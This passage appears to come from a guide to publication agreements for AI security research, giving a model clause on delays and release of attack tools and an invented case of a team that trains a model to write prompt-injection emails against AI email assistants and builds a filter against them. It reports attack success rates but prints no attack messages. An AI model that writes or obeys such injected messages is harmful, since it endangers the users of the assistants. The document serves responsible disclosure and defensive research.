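The team can sometimes avoid sending the tool by having the colleague send a defence instead. The team then runs the attack against it and returns the scores. This takes more of the team's time, and the colleague has to trust the results. The export officer should still check whether the results contain controlled technical details.

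### A model publication clause

The proposed clause below limits how long papers and defences can be delayed, but requires attack tools to pass a test before release. No funder has tried this wording, and a lawyer should adapt it to local rules.

> The team may publish its findings, methods, measurements and defences, and will make its papers free to read. It will report any vulnerability immediately to those who can fix it. Before work starts, the team and the funder will list the results that could help an attacker and appoint an independent reviewer. The team will show the funder any listed result at least 30 days before publishing it. The funder may request a delay only by naming the part concerned and explaining what an attacker could do with it that free tools do not already allow. The reviewer will decide within 14 days. A delay may last up to 90 days from the day the funder received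 the draft, and the reviewer may extend it once, by up to 90 days, if someone is preparing a fix or a warning. The team may then publish. A delay ends early if someone else publishes the same material, and nobody may delay a result because it is embarrassing. The team will release attack code, working attack data and models trained to attack only when the reviewer, who will check every six months, confirms that they add little to what is freely available. Until then, the university may give vetted researchers access or run tests for them, and the funder will pay the cost. The university will check export rules before sharing anything abroad. Either side may appeal within seven days to a panel named in this agreement, which will decide within 14 days, and the result stays private during the appeal. Each year the funder will publish the number of delays, their length and the reasons for them.

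The rule for attack tools could keep some of them private for years, and some researchers will reasonably object. Without it, a team could publish an exploit-writing model after six months even if nothing freely available was nearly as capable. A university that cannot accept this restriction should say so before the project starts, while the team can still choose a design that does not need such a model. For a small grant with no attack work, the first two sentences of the clause may be enough.

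#### Applying the clause

In this invented case, a university team has built a filter to protect AI email assistants from prompt injection. To test it, the team trained an open-weight model to write malicious messages. These messages succeed 60% of the time against an unprotected test assistant, compared with 25% for messages from the best free tool. The filter reduces the success rate of the team's messages to 12%. The messages also work against four of the five commercial assistants the team had permission to test.

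On day 1 the team tells all five companies and sends the funder a draft paper. The team includes the fifth company because a slightly modified attack might work there too. The funder asks for a 90-day delay to the whole paper. The reviewer agrees to delay it because the companies need time to respond, and asks the team to prepare a separate plan for each part of the paper.

| Part | Decision | Reason |
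|---|---|---|
| Finding | Publish on day 90 | Users can turn off automatic replies if they know about the danger. |
| Method | Publish an outline on day 90 and the details later | One company is still working on a fix. |
| Measurements | Publish on day 90 | The scores show how serious the problem is without providing an attack. |
| Defence | Publish on day 90 | Attackers who practise against the filter raise their success rate only from 12% to 19%. |
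| Attack code | Let vetted researchers use it | Other teams need it to test their filters. |
| Attack messages | Give each company those that defeat its product | A public collection would work as a ready-made attack. |
| Attack model's weights | Withhold and check every six months | The model succeeds more than twice as often as the best free tool. |

By day 70, three of the four affected companies have installed better filters. The fourth wants six more months but gives no date for a fix. The funder supports withholding the details of the method for longer because the company has two million users. The reviewer refuses because users can protect themselves by turning off automatic replies, and an open-ended wait would reward the company for doing nothing.

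The funder appeals. Before the panel meets, the company promises in writing to release a fix by day 115, so the panel extends the delay to day 120. A doctoral student on the team has to submit her thesis on day 130, and she can include the full method but not the attack code or the model.

In the meantime, a researcher abroad asks for the attack code to test her own filter. The university's export officer needs several weeks to check whether the team can send it. She sends the team her filter instead, and they run the attack against it and send her the success rate.

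Six months after the first decision, a new free tool succeeds 55% of the time against the same unprotected assistant. The reviewer asks the team to test both its model and the free tool against current commercial assistants. The free tool does almost as well as the model there too, so the reviewer allows the team to release the model, along with an updated filter that defenders have already had for a month.
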